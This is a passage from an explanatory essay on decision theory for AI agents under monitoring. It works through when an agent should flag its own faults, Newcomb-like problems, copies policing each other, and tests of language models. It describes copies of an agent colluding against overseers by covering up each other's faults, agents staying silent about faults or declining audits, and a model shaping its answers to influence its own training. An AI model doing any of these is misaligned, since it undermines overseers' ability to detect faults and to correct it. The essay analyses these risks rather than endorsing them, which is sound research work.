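| Condition on the act | 80 | 10 | 76 | 74 |
| Set the act | 40 | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| Set the rule | 80 | 10 | 55 | 65 |

Setting the rule agrees with the evidential view in the reviewer case and with the causal view in the training case. In the reviewer case, the rule is a cause of both the flag and the assignment. If the agent's rule had been "always flag" when the developer tested it, the probability of an expert reviewer would have been 0.9, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80. In the training case, the regime is a cause of the rule. Setting the rule removes the regime's influence on it, so the agent's credence in each regime stays at one half.

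So it isn't enough to say that an agent should use do(), because the recommended act depends on which variable the agent sets.

The result also depends on when the rule is set. The figures of 80 and 10 come from using a single variable for the rule during the tests and at the time of the choice. A developer who wrote the rule before the tests could bring about those results, but an agent that changes its rule afterward cannot. A graph with separate variables for the earlier and later rules would give that agent 40 for flagging and 50 for silence. Calculating expected utility by setting the rule is therefore right for the developer, but an agent that has already been tested needs a further argument for doing so.

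### Choosing a rule before seeing the evidence

The formula for setting the rule also leaves out the agent's observations. Suppose the agent can see who its reviewer is before it chooses, and the developer tests whether it would flag if it saw that it had an expert. The tests are right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that conditions on what it sees will stay silent, because silence is worth 10 points more with either reviewer. The tests usually detect this, so such agents average 10 points. The best rule is to flag only when the agent sees an expert, which averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81.

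This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, evidential and causal agents average $11,000, because both take two boxes whatever they see. An agent committed to taking one box whenever it sees the million averages $990,010. To act as it would have committed to act, an agent has to evaluate rules and stop conditioning on its observations. This combination is called updatelessness.

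The example needs tests that respond to the rule. If the tests predicted the act and the agent could see the result, the agent might flag only when the tests predicted it wouldn't, so no prediction would be correct. Testing how the agent would respond to one particular observation avoids this problem.

### Functional decision theory and copies

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues for reasoning this way even after the tests. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that other systems may also compute or model. Two working calculators give the same answer to a sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor that models the agent accurately is computing the agent's decision function. A functional agent supposes that this function has a different output and that everything that depends on the output, including the prediction, changes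 too.

With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, this agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, as an evidential agent does. But in the smoking case it smokes, because whatever causes the cancer doesn't depend on a model of anyone's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by asking which commitments a causal agent would make in advance. Before the prediction, it would commit to taking one box, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, since that would not improve its health.

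They conclude that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act. Causal theorists can reply, as they usually do, that even if the agent had good reason before the tests to commit to flagging, that gives it no reason to flag once the tests are over.

Under functional decision theory, the best choice in the reviewer case also depends on how the tests worked. If the developer ran the agent on similar faults and watched what it did, the tests resemble a predictor, and flagging is worth 80 and silence 10. If the developer instead judged the agent by its writing style, which correlates with flagging because of how the agent was trained, the tests resemble the smoking gene, and silence is worth 50 and flagging 40. An agent would have to know which kind of test it had faced, even if both kinds were equally accurate.

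Functional agents and causal agents that set their rule choose differently when they deal with copies of themselves. Suppose two exact copies of a program check each other's work. A copy gains 10 points if it reports the other's faults and loses 50 if the other reports it. Whatever the other does, a copy is 10 points better off if it reports. But each loses 40 if both report, and neither loses anything if both stay silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, reporting) whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

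MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two ways of setting a copy's rule. A physical intervention changes one compiled program but not its copy, so an agent that considers it will report. A logical intervention changes the shared source code's output everywhere, so an agent that considers it will stay silent and expect its copy to do the same. They point out that several proposals for keeping AI systems honest rely on agents policing one another, and that agents reasoning in the second way might collude against their overseers. The reasoning that makes an agent flag its own faults in the reviewer case can therefore lead it to cover up for a copy.

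Nobody has a method for discovering logical dependence by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Physical rules are easier to study, because a developer can assign them to agents at random and record the results.

Conditioning on the rule and functional decision theory differ in the training case, where conditioning on the rule gives 76 for flagging and 74 for silence. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that conditioning on the rule is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. They think the two differ only on problems that philosophers consider possibly ill defined, such as the smoking case. But the training case is well defined, and cases like it may be common, since developers shape the rules of the agents they train.

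### Sequences of choices

An agent under monitoring usually makes many choices, and its later ones may also be evidence about how it was trained. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) consider an agent that alternates between acting and observing in an environment whose hidden state influences both its acts and its observations. They extend evidential decision theory to such sequences in two ways. The agent can predict its next observation by conditioning on its next act alone, or on its whole policy, which is what it would do from now on in each possible situation.

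In one example, half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of cats. An agent can see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and guarantees a cure. An agent that doesn't see the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Infected agents pet a kitten they meet 80 per cent of the time, and healthy ones 20 per cent. Petting a kitten adds 1 to utility, and untreated infection subtracts 10.

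Both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be a sign of infection. An agent that conditions only on its next act values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays for the cure. An agent that conditions on its whole policy treats its plan to leave kittens alone as evidence that it is healthy, even before it meets one, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't go. If all agents skipped the doctor and left kittens alone, half would still be infected, and the average result would be −5.

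An AI agent could make the same mistake about an audit. If it planned to flag every fault it found and took this plan as evidence that it had been trained well, it might decline an audit that it needed.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, under causal decision theory, setting the next act and setting the whole future policy give the same probabilities for the next observation. This is because the agent's later acts can't affect an earlier observation, and setting them provides no evidence about the hidden state. The result is compatible with what happened when we set the rule in the reviewer case, because their causal agent sets only its acts from now on, whereas the developer's tests had already responded to the rule.

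The order of events also affects whether an agent will pay to change itself. In another of their examples, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because it can then expect $700,000. An evidential agent refuses because it expects to take one box anyway.

Evidential agents also avoid looking into the opaque box, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing inside. Similarly, in the original reviewer case, an evidential agent would avoid finding out who its reviewer was, because it knows it would stay silent once it found out. Its expected utility is 72 if it flags without knowing, but 50 if it finds out and stays silent.

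### Models that learn from their own outputs

Agents built on language models raise a related problem even when they aren't choosing how to be monitored. A sequence model predicts the next item from the items so far. When it acts by producing the items it predicts, its outputs become part of the sequence it predicts from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a model can treat those outputs as evidence about facts it has no access to, an error the paper calls self-delusion.

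In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks at random. Because the expert's choice always revealed the prize, the model predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize. If it treats its pick as an intervention, it predicts a one-half chance of finding the prize, which is correct.

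The general error appears in how the model updates its beliefs. Here θ is the hidden fact, a is the model's act, and o is what the model observes afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) describes how an expert who knew θ would act, so it doesn't belong in the calculation when the model chose the act without knowing θ.

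Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model imitated an expert who pulled the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. In three runs of 20 rounds, the model conditioned on its own pulls. It tended to repeat them and settled on a wrong arm in two of the runs. In three other runs, it treated its pulls as interventions, explored more and found the best arm each time. These few runs illustrate the argument but don't show how often real systems make the error.

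The remedy requires training in which the model chooses its own act and an expert then shows what the right act would have been at that point. Recordings of experts aren't enough, because they don't show how an expert would have continued after the model's mistake. According to the paper, the problem should be negligible when observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A conversation in which the user's intentions remain unclear is more vulnerable.

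An agent's acts can be evidence about its past. In the training case, the regime shaped the agent, and 80 per cent of agents that flag are under H2, whereas in the box example the model's pick is independent of where the prize is. A causal agent uses a probability of 0.55 for a fix when it decides whether to flag. Once it has flagged, it should predict a fix with probability 0.76, because it would predict its next training round badly if it learned nothing from its own flag.

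More recent work also uses an agent's acts as evidence. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an agent should model its own behaviour and its environment together, so that it can use the acts it is considering to predict what others will do. This helps if the others reason as the agent does, but it could mislead an agent that overestimates the similarity.

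### What current language models do

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models behave as if their choices were evidence about similar agents. They gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. Several of the models were among their makers' cheaper ones, such as GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

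Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They began to cooperate every time somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level.
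- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70 per cent of the time, at a score of 80 per cent, and its cooperation fell to zero above that.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and cooperated slightly more often as the score rose.

With ten samples, the standard error of a cooperation rate near one half is about 16 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The researchers also had another language model classify the reasons in the models' responses. Appeals to a player's own payoff were common throughout. The argument that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of responses. Responses from GPT 5.4 mini tended to include the argument that it had no control over the other player, which is the argument a causal theorist would make.

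Other results make it doubtful that the models were weighing evidence carefully. Some cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. In another experiment, researchers told five models that the score came from random die rolls or coin tosses, which made it worthless as evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to it anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the score as noise but still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it reached 100 per cent. The models also tended to rate one another as highly similar after reading one another's reasoning, even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed.

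DTBench, a larger set of questions created by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a model's understanding of decision theories separately from which theory it favours. The score is based on 407 questions about Newcomb-like problems, all with correct answers, on which guessing scores 40 per cent. Another 130 questions are about which choices a model favours, and they don't count towards the score because they have no agreed correct answers. Epoch AI publishes results for the benchmark. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, a trend that Oesterheld and colleagues had noticed in 2025.

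These answers don't show which procedure produced them. A model that cooperates with a copy may be conditioning on its act, supposing a different output for the function they both compute, or repeating arguments from its training data. Its stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

The reviewer and training cases together would distinguish between decision theories better than a prisoner's dilemma would. A model that conditions on its act should flag in both cases, one that sets its act should stay silent in both, and one that sets its rule should flag only in the reviewer case. However, an evidential model that was certain of its own disposition would stay silent in the reviewer case, and a model could produce any of these patterns by imitation. If the developer used the answers to decide how to train the model, its answers would also affect its own training, and it might choose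 them for that effect.
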